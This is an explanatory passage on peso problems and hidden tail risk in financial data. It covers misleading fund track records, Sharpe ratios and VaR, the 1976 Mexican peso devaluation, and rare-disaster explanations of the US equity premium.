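# Peso Problems and Hidden Tail Risk in Financial Track Records

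## What a peso problem is and why a clean record can mislead

A peso problem occurs when data mislead because they don't include a rare event that people rightly expect. Suppose traders see a small chance each month that a government will devalue its currency. They will hold that currency only if it pays them extra interest. Until the devaluation comes, the record shows traders collecting extra interest for bearing the risk of an event that hasn't happened. Someone looking at that record could wrongly conclude that the market is badly mistaken or that the extra interest is free money. The name comes from the Mexican peso, which paid high interest rates for years under a fixed exchange rate before it fell in 1976.

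Economists define the term slightly differently. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, use it to describe how low-probability events that do not occur in the sample affect inference, and they call the missing event the peso event. Evans (1996), in *Peso Problems*, defines it more broadly to cover any possible abrupt shift in the shocks that hit an economy, so long as it affects what rational market participants expect. Under this definition, the event need not be a crash.

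Lewis (1991) looked for such an effect in US interest rates between 1979 and 1982, when markets may have been expecting a switch in monetary policy. In an invented example, traders give a 10 percent chance each month to a rise of 2 percentage points, so their average forecast is 0.2 points above today's rate. Every month without the rise, the forecast turns out 0.2 points too high. After two years without the rise, a statistician would call the forecasts biased, even though the traders had the odds exactly right. The Philadelphia Fed (2000), a regional bank of the US central bank, also warned general readers that financial markets can look flawed when they are not, because prices allow for extreme possibilities.

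In those examples the traders understand the risk, and only people who study the data afterwards are misled. The problem is wider with investment funds, because a fund can take on tail risk, the risk of a very large and very unlikely loss, while its investors see only monthly returns and may never have considered such a loss. This is not strictly a peso problem, but the statistical trouble is the same, since the record lacks the month that matters most, the one with the large loss. Rajan (2005), then research director of the International Monetary Fund, argued in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* that tail risks are typically the easiest for a manager to conceal from investors who get periodic reports. These risks pay generously when no such loss occurs, so the manager seems to beat rivals who take the same visible risk.

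The two can also occur together. Suppose a fund earns money by insuring others against a crash. The price of the insurance reflects the possibility of a crash, so an economist who studies that price over a decade without one faces a peso problem. During the same decade, the fund's investors may mistake the premiums for skill.

### Put options, leverage and the usual measures of risk

A put option is a contract that lets its buyer sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, and so insures the buyer against a fall. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and a fund charges $1 for a put with a strike of 90 that expires at the end of the month. The put is out of the money, meaning it would pay nothing at today's price. If the index ends the month above 90, the fund keeps the dollar. If it ends at 70, the fund owes the buyer $20 and loses $19 on the trade.

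Lo (2001) pointed out in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* that returns from selling such puts are positive most of the time, with infrequent but extreme losses. There is nothing wrong with the business in itself. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, have a similar pattern of returns from selling catastrophe cover. But Lo added that they know the loss profile and set their reserves accordingly.

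Leverage is the amount of assets a fund holds per dollar of its investors' capital. A fund with $1 of capital and $2 of borrowed money holds $3 of assets, so its leverage is 3. If those assets fall by 20 percent, the investors lose 60 percent. Leverage multiplies gains in the same way, so it can turn a small profit into a respectable one.

Investors usually judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns (a measure of how far they scatter around their average). William Sharpe introduced it in 1966. The ratio suits returns that follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, warned that it does not suit strategies with lopsided returns. The returns from put selling are very lopsided. Until a crash comes, the small, steady gains keep the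 standard deviation low and the ratio high. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, found that, for a given expected return, the strategies with high Sharpe ratios make regular modest profits and occasionally crash. They suspected that the peso problem "may be ubiquitous" wherever the industry rewards managers for the ratio.

Banks and funds also use Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a given period. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 95 percent means a 5 percent chance of losing more than $10 million in a day, but it does not measure how much more. Analysts commonly estimate VaR either from past returns, which contain few or no extreme months, or by assuming a normal distribution, which hedge fund returns do not follow.

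### A strategy that nearly always wins

A strategy might gain 1 percent in a month with probability 0.98 and lose 60 percent with probability 0.02. Its expected monthly return is 0.98 × 1 percent minus 0.02 × 60 percent, or about −0.2 percent, so investors who knew the odds would not choose it to make money.

Yet the chance of a clean month is 0.98, so the chance of three clean years is 0.98^36, or 48 percent, and the chance of five is 30 percent. After five clean years, a $100 investment would have grown to $182, a gain of almost 13 percent a year without a losing month. A single bad month would then cut the $182 to $73.

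The standard measures make this strategy look excellent. In a clean record every month is the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio has no upper limit. With a more realistic standard deviation of 1 percentage point a month, the annual ratio is still about 3.5, taking the risk-free rate as zero. The true ratio, including the bad months, is slightly below zero. VaR at the 95 percent level also misses the risk. A 60 percent loss has a 2 percent chance of happening, which falls within the 5 percent that VaR excludes, so VaR shows no loss even if the analyst knows the true odds.

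A teaching exercise, *Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management*, runs a strategy of this type on real market data. Each month its imaginary fund sells enough puts, with a strike 20 percent below the US stock market, to raise 3 percent of its assets, and it keeps its money in riskless government debt. Between the end of 1993 and October 2025 the fund goes bust three times, in August 1998, October 2008 and March 2020, and reopens each time with fresh money. Its Sharpe ratio over the whole period is −0.13, but it is about 1.5 if those three months are left out.

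Those figures show how the trap works, but they are less reliable as a measure of its size. The example prices every option at the same constant volatility, which makes puts with strikes so far below the market almost free, so the fund has to sell puts on stock worth more than two thousand times its own assets to raise its 3 percent. A fund selling at actual market prices would need far fewer puts and might have survived some of those months.

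Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed how a manager with no skill can build a clean record by matching a skilled manager's returns for as long as luck holds. In each period the manager sells options that are unlikely to pay out, invests the proceeds in the fund, and sets the strike so that the premiums raise the fund's value by exactly the target. The fund hits its target if the options expire worthless and loses everything if they pay out. At fair prices the expected loss offsets the gain, so a fund that multiplies its value by x in this way survives the period with probability at least 1/x.

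For a manager who wants to beat the safe rate by 10 percent a year for ten years, that probability is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6 percent. If the fund starts at $100 million and charges the customary 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits, the manager can expect to earn somewhat over $40 million in fees over that period. By the same formula, a manager aiming at 1 percent a month has a 55 percent chance of getting through five years.

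### What a run of clean months rules out

If a loss has probability p each month and the months are independent, the chance of n clean months is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is the rule of three: after n independent trials with no failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule has been used mostly in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons at the time were reporting no complications from keyhole operations, and the researchers reminded them that a complication can still happen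 even if it has not happened in a series.

For 60 clean months the bound is 3/60, or 5 percent a month. Five clean years therefore cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that a fund loses 60 percent of its value in one month out of twenty, a rate that would ruin its investors. The 2 percent risk in the toy strategy is well within the bound.

Its investors want to know whether the strategy makes money on average. With a gain of 1 percent and a loss of 60 percent, it breaks even at a loss probability of about 1.64 percent a month. They would need roughly 183 clean months, a little over fifteen years, to push the upper bound on the loss probability below that. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats months as independent trials with a constant loss probability. Sixty months of one long calm market provide much less evidence than sixty independent trials.

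Estimating the rate, as opposed to putting a ceiling on it, takes much more data. Lo made the calculation for an event with a true probability of 5 percent a year. The natural estimate is the share of years in which the event occurred, and over T years its standard error (the typical size of its miss) is the square root of p(1 − p)/T. If the standard error is to be 1 percentage point, then

T = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years.

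All those centuries of data would narrow the estimate only to a range of about 3 to 7 percent. Lo used this calculation to criticize VaR, which depends on this kind of probability. The same formula requires less time for the toy strategy because its data are monthly rather than yearly. Estimating its 2 percent monthly risk of a 60 percent loss with a standard error of half a percentage point would still take 784 months, or about 65 years. The strategy would suffer about sixteen such losses in that time.

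### How far a clean record should shift a belief

None of this makes a clean record worthless. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives its value. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a fund is secretly the toy strategy and an 80 percent chance that it is a safe fund with the same 1 percent monthly gains. The safe fund is certain to show five clean years and the toy strategy does so 30 percent of the time, so the revised probability is

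(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.07.

Five clean years cut the investor's suspicion from 20 percent to 7 percent. If the feared strategy had a 0.2 percent chance of a loss each month instead of 2 percent, it would produce five clean years 89 percent of the time, almost as often as the safe fund. The same record would then lower the suspicion only to 18 percent.

| Clean record | Upper bound on monthly loss rate (3/n) | Suspicion left if the feared risk is 2% a month | Suspicion left if it is 0.2% a month |
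|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8.3% | 11% | 19% |
| 5 years | 5% | 7% | 18% |
| 10 years | 2.5% | 2% | 16% |

So a clean record is decent evidence against frequent disasters but nearly useless for ruling out rare ones. A rare risk can still be worth taking. With a 0.2 percent chance of disaster each month, the toy strategy has an expected return of about 0.9 percent a month, and a well-informed investor might accept it. But the investor cannot learn from the clean record that the risk exists.

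Much depends on the starting 20 percent, because conclusions drawn from clean records are especially sensitive to the starting belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the risk of 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, and with a starting belief centred on that figure, the bound was 0.11 percent, about sixteen times lower.

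They also found that claiming ignorance does not avoid the choice, because the standard ways of expressing ignorance disagree when no events have been observed. For the toy strategy after 60 clean months, a flat prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gives a 1.6 percent chance of a loss next month. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near zero and one, gives 0.8 percent. If the strategy gains 1 percent in a clean month and loses 60 percent in a bad one, an investor using the flat prior would expect to earn almost nothing, and one using the Jeffreys prior about half a percent a month. Winkler and colleagues advised using whatever information one has about p instead of feigning ignorance. For a fund, that information has to come from outside its own clean months.

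### Why the loss may be missing

The simplest reason for a record to show no loss is that such losses are rare. The chance of a loss is the same every month, and the fund has been lucky so far. The formulas above describe this case exactly, and in this case waiting for more data helps, though slowly.

A record may also be clean because conditions have not yet changed. The risk could be close to zero while a government defends its currency or markets stay calm, and large once that stops. Lewis described this kind of delay, in which the market expects a policy change that takes a long time to come, so its forecasts look consistently wrong in a short sample. More months of data under the old conditions add very little information about the risk after a change. Lo gave an example of how a single overall figure can hide such a change. A portfolio might have a weekly VaR of $10 million overall,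 but $100 million if the stock market falls by 5 percent or more and $1 million otherwise. If years passed without such a fall, the owner would learn only about the $1 million figure.

Track records also suffer from survivorship bias, the distortion that arises when failures drop out of the data. Few hedge fund databases keep the histories of closed funds, partly for legal reasons and partly because their users want to find managers they can still hire. If 100 funds start the toy strategy and each closes after its first big loss, about 30 remain five years later, with 1,800 clean months between them. An analyst who pooled those months and applied the rule of three would put the monthly risk below 0.17 percent, less than a tenth of the true risk. More data of this kind would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

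Choosing a fund because it has done well creates a similar illusion even when no fund has closed. Lo considered a group of managers with no skill, whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero, and calculated the ratio that the luckiest of them would show on average. It is 1.16 with five managers and 2.04 with thirty, so an investor who saw only the best record would mistake luck for exceptional skill.

Finally, someone may be hiding the loss. A manager can do this while reporting every return accurately, by picking trades whose losses are unlikely to come before the bonus is paid. *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* models managers who give up profitable trades for losing ones that make them look more skilled for a while. In the model, the best way to look skilled is to take on hidden tail risk, and impatient managers are more likely to do so. Other managers commit fraud, as in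 the case of Allianz's Structured Alpha funds, where risk reports were falsified.

A manager's intent is hard to establish from outside, and it makes little difference to the investor's money. Foster and Young observed that a con artist and an honest trader who mistakes luck for talent leave their clients in essentially the same position. They also found that none of the usual remedies, such as delaying bonuses, making managers invest in their own funds and fining them for poor results, would keep unskilled managers out. The later published version of their work, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on past returns alone. Investors would also need to see the managers' positions and strategies.

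## The Mexican peso, 1954–1976

From April 1954 to August 1976 the Mexican government held the peso at 0.08 US dollars, or 12.50 pesos to the dollar. For most of those years there was little reason to doubt that the rate would hold. Until 1971 the economy grew by about 6 percent a year with inflation of about 3 percent, and the public deficit was very small. But between 1972 and 1975 the deficit before interest payments rose from less than 1 percent of national output to 6 percent, and the government paid for it by creating money and borrowing abroad. At the end of August 1976 the government abandoned the fixed rate, and the peso fell to about 0.05 dollars.

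Traders in Chicago had allowed for a fall well before that. They traded peso futures, contracts to exchange pesos for dollars on a set date at a price fixed in advance. Buyers who signed a year ahead paid 2.6 percent less than the official rate for pesos due in June 1975, and 2.7 percent less for pesos due in June 1976. The peso was still worth $0.08 on both dates, so a buyer of a million pesos made about $2,080 on the first contract and $2,160 on the second. The discount was not a result of thin trading, since peso futures were among the most active in the world in 1973, 1975 and 1976, according to *Eficiencia en futuros y opciones*, a thesis on these contracts.

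Peso deposits also paid more interest than dollar deposits, and arbitrage links this gap to the futures discount. Suppose a dollar deposit pays 6 percent a year and year-ahead pesos sell at a 2.6 percent discount. A peso deposit should then pay about 8.8 percent. If it paid more, a bank could change dollars into pesos, deposit them, immediately sell the proceeds in the futures market, and make a guaranteed profit.

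To a statistician in July 1976, the discount would have looked like a persistent forecasting error. If a futures price is the traders' forecast, the forecast had repeatedly been too low by about the same amount. Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect the available information. In such a market, nobody can predict this month's error from last month's, but anyone could have done so with peso futures.

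### How a correct forecast can be wrong every time

Lizondo (1983), in *Interest Differential and Covered Arbitrage*, showed how this can happen when the traders make no mistake at all. Let S₀ be the fixed rate, S₁ the rate after a devaluation and p the probability of a devaluation before the contract falls due. If traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff, the futures price F equals the expected rate:

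F = (1 − p)S₀ + pS₁

The error is the rate that actually arrives minus the futures price. If nothing happens, it is

S₀ − F = p(S₀ − S₁),

which is small and positive. If the government devalues, it is

S₁ − F = −(1 − p)(S₀ − S₁),

which is large and negative. The first error comes with probability 1 − p and the second with probability p, so they cancel out on average. But a sample that ends before the devaluation contains only the small positive errors.

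With a discount of 2.6 percent, F is 0.07792 dollars. If traders expected a fall to 0.05, then

p = (0.08 − 0.07792) / (0.08 − 0.05) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percent a year. The buyer gains 0.00208 dollars per peso in a quiet year and loses 0.02792 in a devaluation, so one bad year wipes out more than thirteen good ones. The calculation depends on the assumed size of the fall, because the discount reveals only the probability multiplied by the size. Traders who expected a fall to 0.06 would have needed a probability of about 10 percent to arrive at the same price.

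Many accounts put the peso's 1976 fall at 46 percent, but that number is a logarithmic change, which economists like because it treats rises and falls symmetrically. The simple fall, from $0.08 to about $0.05, was about 37.5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.08/0.05 is 0.47, and the one-point difference from 46 percent comes from rounding the new rate. Someone who mistook 46 percent for the simple fall would underestimate the yearly probability of a devaluation, putting it at under 6 percent.

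One devaluation is far too little evidence to tell whether 7 percent was a reasonable figure. One in about 22 years suggests a rate of 4.5 percent a year, which would justify a discount of only 1.7 percent. But by the rule of three, even 22 years without a devaluation would have been consistent with any rate up to about 14 percent. The danger was also surely greater in 1975, when the deficit was 6 percent of output, than in 1960. Traders may have judged the odds well, or they may have been too pessimistic and a devaluation happened anyway.

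Lizondo also explained why the errors tend to be similar from one month to the next. The conditions that make a devaluation likely, such as low foreign currency reserves or political instability, change slowly, so if the danger was high last month and nothing happened, it is probably still high this month. Standard tests also treat this correlation over time as evidence against market efficiency.

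The pattern came back soon after the devaluation. Lizondo collected 43 monthly forecast errors from May 1977 to December 1980, when the peso was officially free to move but barely did. The forward price, which is like a futures price but set in contracts made through banks, overestimated the peso's fall in 41 of those months, and the correlation between one month's error and the next was 0.73. This market would also have looked inefficient under the usual test, but Mexico devalued again in February 1982.

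He repeated the exercise using the gap between peso and dollar deposit rates as the forecast, and the errors averaged 0.027 pesos per dollar, against 0.196 for forward prices. Lizondo warned against concluding that savers forecast better than traders, because the Mexican authorities set the rates on peso deposits, which may have kept them from rising enough to cover the peso's expected fall. The simple arbitrage in the example above also worked badly in practice. For July 1979 to December 1980, Lizondo found that trading costs could explain only a small part of the gaps between forward prices and interest rates. He suggested that obstacles in the forward market and taxes on currency gains explained the rest. Futures prices are therefore better evidence of what traders expected, even though the peso story usually starts from bank deposits.

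### Who noticed the problem and who named it

The term "peso problem" is often credited to Milton Friedman, who is said to have attributed the gap between Mexican and American deposit rates to fear of a peso devaluation. Nobody has established where the term began.

*Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (Obstfeld, 1987) credits Kenneth Rogoff with first noticing, in peso futures prices from before August 1976, how a possible devaluation affects tests of market efficiency. In 1977 Rogoff wrote an unpublished paper on expectations in the currency market. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility* (1980), tested the martingale model of currency futures, which holds that today's futures price is the best forecast of tomorrow's. Peso futures are hard to test this way because, until the devaluation, a buyer could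 profit month after month even though the price was fair.

The phrase was in print by 1980, in the title of Krasker (1980), *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*. Krasker's data came from trading between the German mark and the British pound during the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s. Earlier researchers had concluded that this market was inefficient. Krasker argued that the standard tests are not always valid when there is a small probability of an event that would move the exchange rate a long way, then built an alternative test for the German data and reversed their conclusion. In a hyperinflation, the obvious such event is a reform that suddenly stops the currency's collapse, which would benefit anyone holding marks.

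Lizondo (1983), in *Foreign exchange futures prices under fixed exchange rates*, developed a formal model of futures prices in the Mexican episode, which Obstfeld called elegant. Blanco (1986), in *The Term Structure of the Futures Exchange Rates*, applied a model of a fixed-rate currency to Chicago prices for three-, six- and nine-month peso contracts between 1973 and 1981, and reported that it accounted for a significant part of their movement. This supports the view that the discounts reflected a calculation about the peso's prospects, since persistent pessimism alone would not make prices move with the model.

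The idea of a peso problem is older than the term and was never limited to Mexico. Obstfeld traced the first theoretical analysis to Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson, who in 1978 studied the price of gold while governments were threatening to intervene in the gold market.

### The same problem without a fixed rate

A peso problem can arise even when the exchange rate floats. In Obstfeld's model, the exchange rate depends on the current and expected future money supply. Each period there is a fixed probability that the government will permanently increase the money supply, which would weaken the currency. The expected size of the increase shrinks over time because traders take the possibility less seriously the longer it fails to happen. An economist then studies data from a period in which the increase never happened.

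The economist would find forecasts that look biased, as in Mexico, but would also find that the rational forecast gets the direction wrong month after month while no increase in the money supply comes. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month of a 20 percent increase, the expected size of that increase shrinks by 5 percent a month, and a 1-point rise in expected depreciation weakens today's rate by 10 percent. By Obstfeld's formulas, traders should expect the currency to lose about 0.22 percent over the coming month. If no increase comes, it gains about 0.11 percent instead, because the expected increase is now smaller and the currency no longer has to be so cheap.

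This result was useful because real forecasts showed the same pattern. Obstfeld compared one-month interest rate gaps with the later movements of the yen, the French franc, the German mark and the British pound against the dollar from February 1975 to January 1985. If interest rates predicted exchange rates without bias, the slope relating the two would be 1 for each currency. All four slopes were negative, from −0.5 for the franc to −2.2 for the yen, although only the yen's was clearly different from zero. Investors in the carry trade, who borrow in low-interest currencies and lend in high-interest ones, profit from such wrong-way movements.

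Third, the model implies that the spread of the forecast errors changes over time, because forecasts are less certain while the increase is still possible than after it has happened. Tests that assume a constant spread can give misleading results. Obstfeld described the whole problem as one of inference from small samples and thought a reliable test would need many similar episodes, including some in which the government did act.

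### A risk premium or slow learning

There are two other good explanations for a discount that persists, and neither requires traders to be foolish.

Part of the discount may be a risk premium. Lizondo's formula assumes risk-neutral traders, but somebody who buys pesos for future delivery may lose a third of their value in a bad year and will probably want to be paid for that risk. The discount would then be the sum of the expected loss and the premium. If 1 point of the 2.6 percent was premium, the other 1.6 points imply a devaluation probability of only about 4.3 percent a year. This is close to the 4.5 percent implied by one devaluation in 22 years, but an estimate based on a single event is weak evidence. The premium may itself compensate traders for devaluation risk, so it does not rule out a peso problem.

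The other explanation is that traders are slow to learn about a change that has already taken place. Lewis (1989), in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, modelled this for the US dollar, which was stronger in the early 1980s than forward prices had predicted. Around the autumn of 1981, Americans began to want more money than past behaviour implied, and the Federal Reserve did not fully meet the extra demand, so the dollar should have risen. In the model, traders cannot tell at first whether the change is lasting or just noise. They assign a probability to each, base their forecasts on the weighted average, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in. Until they are convinced the change is lasting, their forecasts of the dollar are too low on average. With conservative assumptions, Lewis found that learning could account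 for about half of the forecast error implied by forward prices.

In Mexico's case, the change would be that the government became more careful with its currency after 1954. Suppose traders began by giving equal odds to a careless government, with a 7 percent chance of devaluing each year, and a careful one, with a 0.5 percent chance. If a devaluation would cut the peso's value by 37.5 percent, the fair discount starts at 1.4 percent. After twenty years without a devaluation, traders would put the probability of a careless government at about 21 percent, and the fair discount would be down to 0.7 percent. The actual discounts on the 1975 and 1976 contracts were far larger and did not shrink from one year to the next. That counts against learning as the main explanation, though two contracts are thin evidence and the rising deficit would have pushed discounts up even if traders were learning.

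Better data could separate the three explanations. If learning is the cause, errors should fade with time after an identifiable change, even without a devaluation to balance them. If the cause is a pure peso problem, the gains of quiet years and the losses of devaluations should cancel out over a sample with enough devaluations. If it is a risk premium, buyers should still profit after counting every devaluation. Surveys also help, because they record expectations separately from the premium. Lewis cited survey evidence that market participants underpredicted the dollar in the early 1980s, which suggests that a risk premium was not the only cause. A survey of Chicago peso traders in 1975 would have been just as useful for the peso.

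Answering the question from prices alone takes a very long time. In the example with a 1-point premium, the buyer's yearly profit has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, nearly all of it from the rare devaluation. We would need about 230 years of data from a country whose government and exchange rate policy never changed before the average profit was two standard errors above zero. Pooling many currencies reduces the number of years needed, as long as their devaluations do not all happen at once.

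## The American stock market and disasters missing from its record

Investors in American shares may have earned extra returns because they feared a collapse that, unlike the 1976 peso devaluation, has never happened. Between 1889 and 1978, the Standard and Poor's index of large American companies returned an average of 6.98 percent a year after inflation, while safe short-term debt returned 0.80 percent. The gap of 6.18 percentage points is called the equity premium. Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, argued that it was far too large for standard economic theory to explain.

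Shares should pay more than safe debt because they are riskier. In the standard theory, an asset is risky if it pays badly when people are already poor. Economists measure this with a pricing weight (or stochastic discount factor), which is how much investors value a dollar received in a given state of the world. The weight depends on people's consumption and their coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 4, a dollar is worth 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.5 times as much, after consumption falls by 10 percent. But American consumption per person grew by about 1.8 percent a year with a standard deviation of only 3.6 percentage points, so such falls were rare and shares should have needed only a small premium.

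Mehra and Prescott built a model economy with the same consumption growth as the United States and tried every coefficient of risk aversion up to 10, although most of the studies they cited put it between 1 and 2. The largest premium they could get, while keeping the safe interest rate between 0 and 4 percent, was 0.35 percentage points.

Assuming more risk aversion makes the model's interest rate too high. People who expect to be richer next year want to borrow against that income, and a higher coefficient of risk aversion makes them want to borrow more, so interest rates must rise to discourage them. In a later survey, Mehra and Prescott calculated that a coefficient of 10 implies a safe interest rate of 12.7 percent and a premium of only 1.4 percentage points. A coefficient of 48 can match the American averages for both, but only if people value satisfaction next year at 55 percent of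 satisfaction today.

### Rietz's missing depression

The model had good years and bad years of equal size, and no crashes. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a third, very unlikely kind of year in which consumption collapses. Investors who know about it demand a high return on shares. If no crash comes, shareholders have been "compensated for the crashes that happened not to occur". Rietz tried three sizes of crash, and each could reproduce the American averages:

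| Fall in consumption in the crash year | Chance per year | Coefficient of risk aversion | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | 8.85 | 0.84% | 6.49 points |
| about 50% | 0.3% | 5.30 | 0.89% | 6.15 points |
| about 98% | 0.01% | 1.59 | 0.86% | 6.17 points |

In the Great Depression, American consumption per person fell by 22 percent over four years, so even the mildest of these crashes is worse than anything in the sample.

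The table also shows the argument's main weakness. The same two averages fit either a severe slump every seventy years or the near-total loss of output once in ten thousand years. The American record is too short to tell which is right, because a ninety-year period would miss the mildest crash 28 percent of the time and the worst one 99 percent of the time. A theorist who can choose the size and odds of an unseen disaster, and also how much people dislike risk, can explain almost any premium. The peso discount had a milder form of this problem, since it revealed only the probability of a devaluation multiplied by its size.

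Mehra and Prescott (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium: A Solution?*, did not accept that Rietz had solved the puzzle. In a later survey, they objected that even with a risk aversion coefficient of 10, Rietz needed a 1-in-100 chance each year of a 25 percent fall in consumption, and that no such fall appears in the US data. This is a weak objection to a peso problem, because an event with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 40 percent chance of not occurring in ninety years. The more serious problem was that Rietz had no independent evidence for the probability he assumed.

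### How a small chance of disaster changes returns

*Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, normal growth of 2.5 percent a year and impatience of 3 percent a year. In a simplified example that uses these values and ignores ordinary ups and downs, shares and safe bonds would both return about 13.9 percent a year in a world without disasters.

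Now add a 1.7 percent chance each year that consumption and company payouts fall by 40 percent. A dollar in the disaster is worth 1/0.6⁴, or 7.7 times an ordinary dollar. A bond pays $1 in either case. A share pays $1 in a normal year and $0.60 in a disaster. Compared with a certain dollar in the disaster-free world, they are worth

bond: 0.983 × 1 + 0.017 × 7.7 × 1 = 1.114

share: 0.983 × 1 + 0.017 × 7.7 × 0.60 = 1.062

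The bond's price rises 11 percent because the bond pays in full when people need the money most, so its return drops to 1.139/1.114 − 1, or 2.2 percent. The share pays $0.993 on average, so its expected return is 0.993 × 1.139/1.062 − 1, or 6.5 percent. Both returns are lower than before, but the bond's has fallen much further, which leaves an equity premium of 4.3 points.

In years without a disaster, the share earns 7.3 percent, so a century without one would show a premium of about 5 points. Only 0.7 points of that premium are a peso problem in the strict sense. The other 4.3 points compensate investors for the real risk of disaster. Barro found a similarly small effect in the full model, where leaving disasters out of the sample raises the measured premium by just 0.4 points.

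A good approximation for the premium is

p × b × (1/(1 − b)⁴ − 1),

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster and b is the fraction lost. With p at 1.7 percent, a loss of 29 percent gives a premium of 1.4 points, and a loss of 50 percent gives nearly 13. The result therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst disasters are.

### Counting collapses in other countries

Barro looked for the missing disasters in twentieth-century data on 35 countries, compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison. He found 60 falls in output per person of 15 percent or more, excluding five that came with demobilization after the world wars. That is a frequency of 1.7 percent a year over 3,500 country-years. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent.

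With these figures and a coefficient of 4, Barro's model gives a premium of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.16 without disasters. Companies also borrow, which makes their shares riskier, and with 50 cents of debt per dollar of equity the premium rises to 5.4 points. The actual premium in seven large rich economies was about 7 points. The model matches it if the coefficient is raised to 4.3, but lowering the coefficient to 3 cuts the premium to 2.4 points.

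Maddison often filled gaps in the data with guesses, and the gaps tended to come during the worst crises. His output series for Mexico follows a smooth trend through the country's revolution and civil war. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, rebuilt many of the series and added consumption. They left out Malaysia and Singapore, whose data stop during the Second World War, because the missing years almost surely contain a collapse. Counting falls of 10 percent or more, they found 95 in consumption across 24 countries and 152 in output across 36. This implies a disaster probability of about 3.5 percent a year, with an average fall of 21 to 22 percent. With these figures, a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3.5 was enough to produce an equity premium of about 7 percentage points.

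In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) used a statistical model to estimate when each disaster began and ended, based on consumption data from 24 countries. In the average disaster, consumption fell by about 30 percent over six years and later recovered roughly half of the loss.

### Whether other countries' disasters apply to America

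All these estimates assume that an American investor faces roughly the same odds of disaster as a German or Chilean one. Nakamura and colleagues called this a strong assumption and made it because disasters are too rare to estimate separately for each country.

There are good reasons to doubt that the American record reflects the true risk of disaster. Since 1815, no war has destroyed much of America's productive capacity, apart from the Civil War in the Confederacy. Barro and Ursúa tested consumption growth in 21 countries, and only in the United States was it consistent with a normal distribution. But America did have one disaster by Barro's definition, the 31 percent fall in output between 1929 and 1933. The chance of exactly one disaster in a century is 31 percent if the true risk is 1.7 percent a year, and 30 percent if it is 0.5 percent. So the American record is almost no help in telling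 these two rates apart, even though the first implies a premium more than three times as large.

The count from abroad is also weaker evidence than 60 independent events would be, because 47 of Barro's 60 disasters belong to the First World War, the Great Depression or the Second World War. Barro noted that one could instead count these as three global shocks in a century. Observing three events in a century is consistent, at the 95 percent level, with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 per century.

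Ten of Barro's 60 collapses were of 45 percent or more, and all ten happened around the Second World War in countries that Germany, Italy or Japan governed or occupied. If we put the 60 collapses into the approximate formula one at a time, those ten produce about 85 percent of the premium.

Safe debt often loses value in wars too, which complicates the disaster explanation for the premium on shares. During the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3 percent a year after inflation, while government bills gained 7.5 percent. During the Second World War, shares lost 13.5 percent a year and bills lost 18 percent, mostly because of inflation. Disasters justify a premium on shares over bills only when bills do better than shares.

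Barro allowed for this by assuming that bills lose as much as the economy does in 40 percent of disasters. The figure comes from 25 of the 60 cases, all linked to major wars. But the calculation treats such losses as equally likely in small and large disasters. If bills lose value only in those 25 cases, the premium before company borrowing drops from 3.6 points to about 0.6, because those cases include the ten worst collapses. Barro and Ursúa found the same weakness in a different way. Their results held under several changes but not when they kept only the crises unrelated to war.

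That estimate of 0.6 points is probably too harsh on the theory. Wartime prices are unreliable, since Germany controlled share prices from 1943 to 1948 and the French stock market closed in 1940 and 1941. Nakamura and colleagues judged that short-term bonds gave substantial protection in about 70 percent of disasters. Even so, the theory works only if Americans fear a collapse as bad as those of wartime Europe and Asia in which the US government still pays its debts in money that has kept its value. The historical count includes very few such collapses.

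### Slow collapses and recoveries

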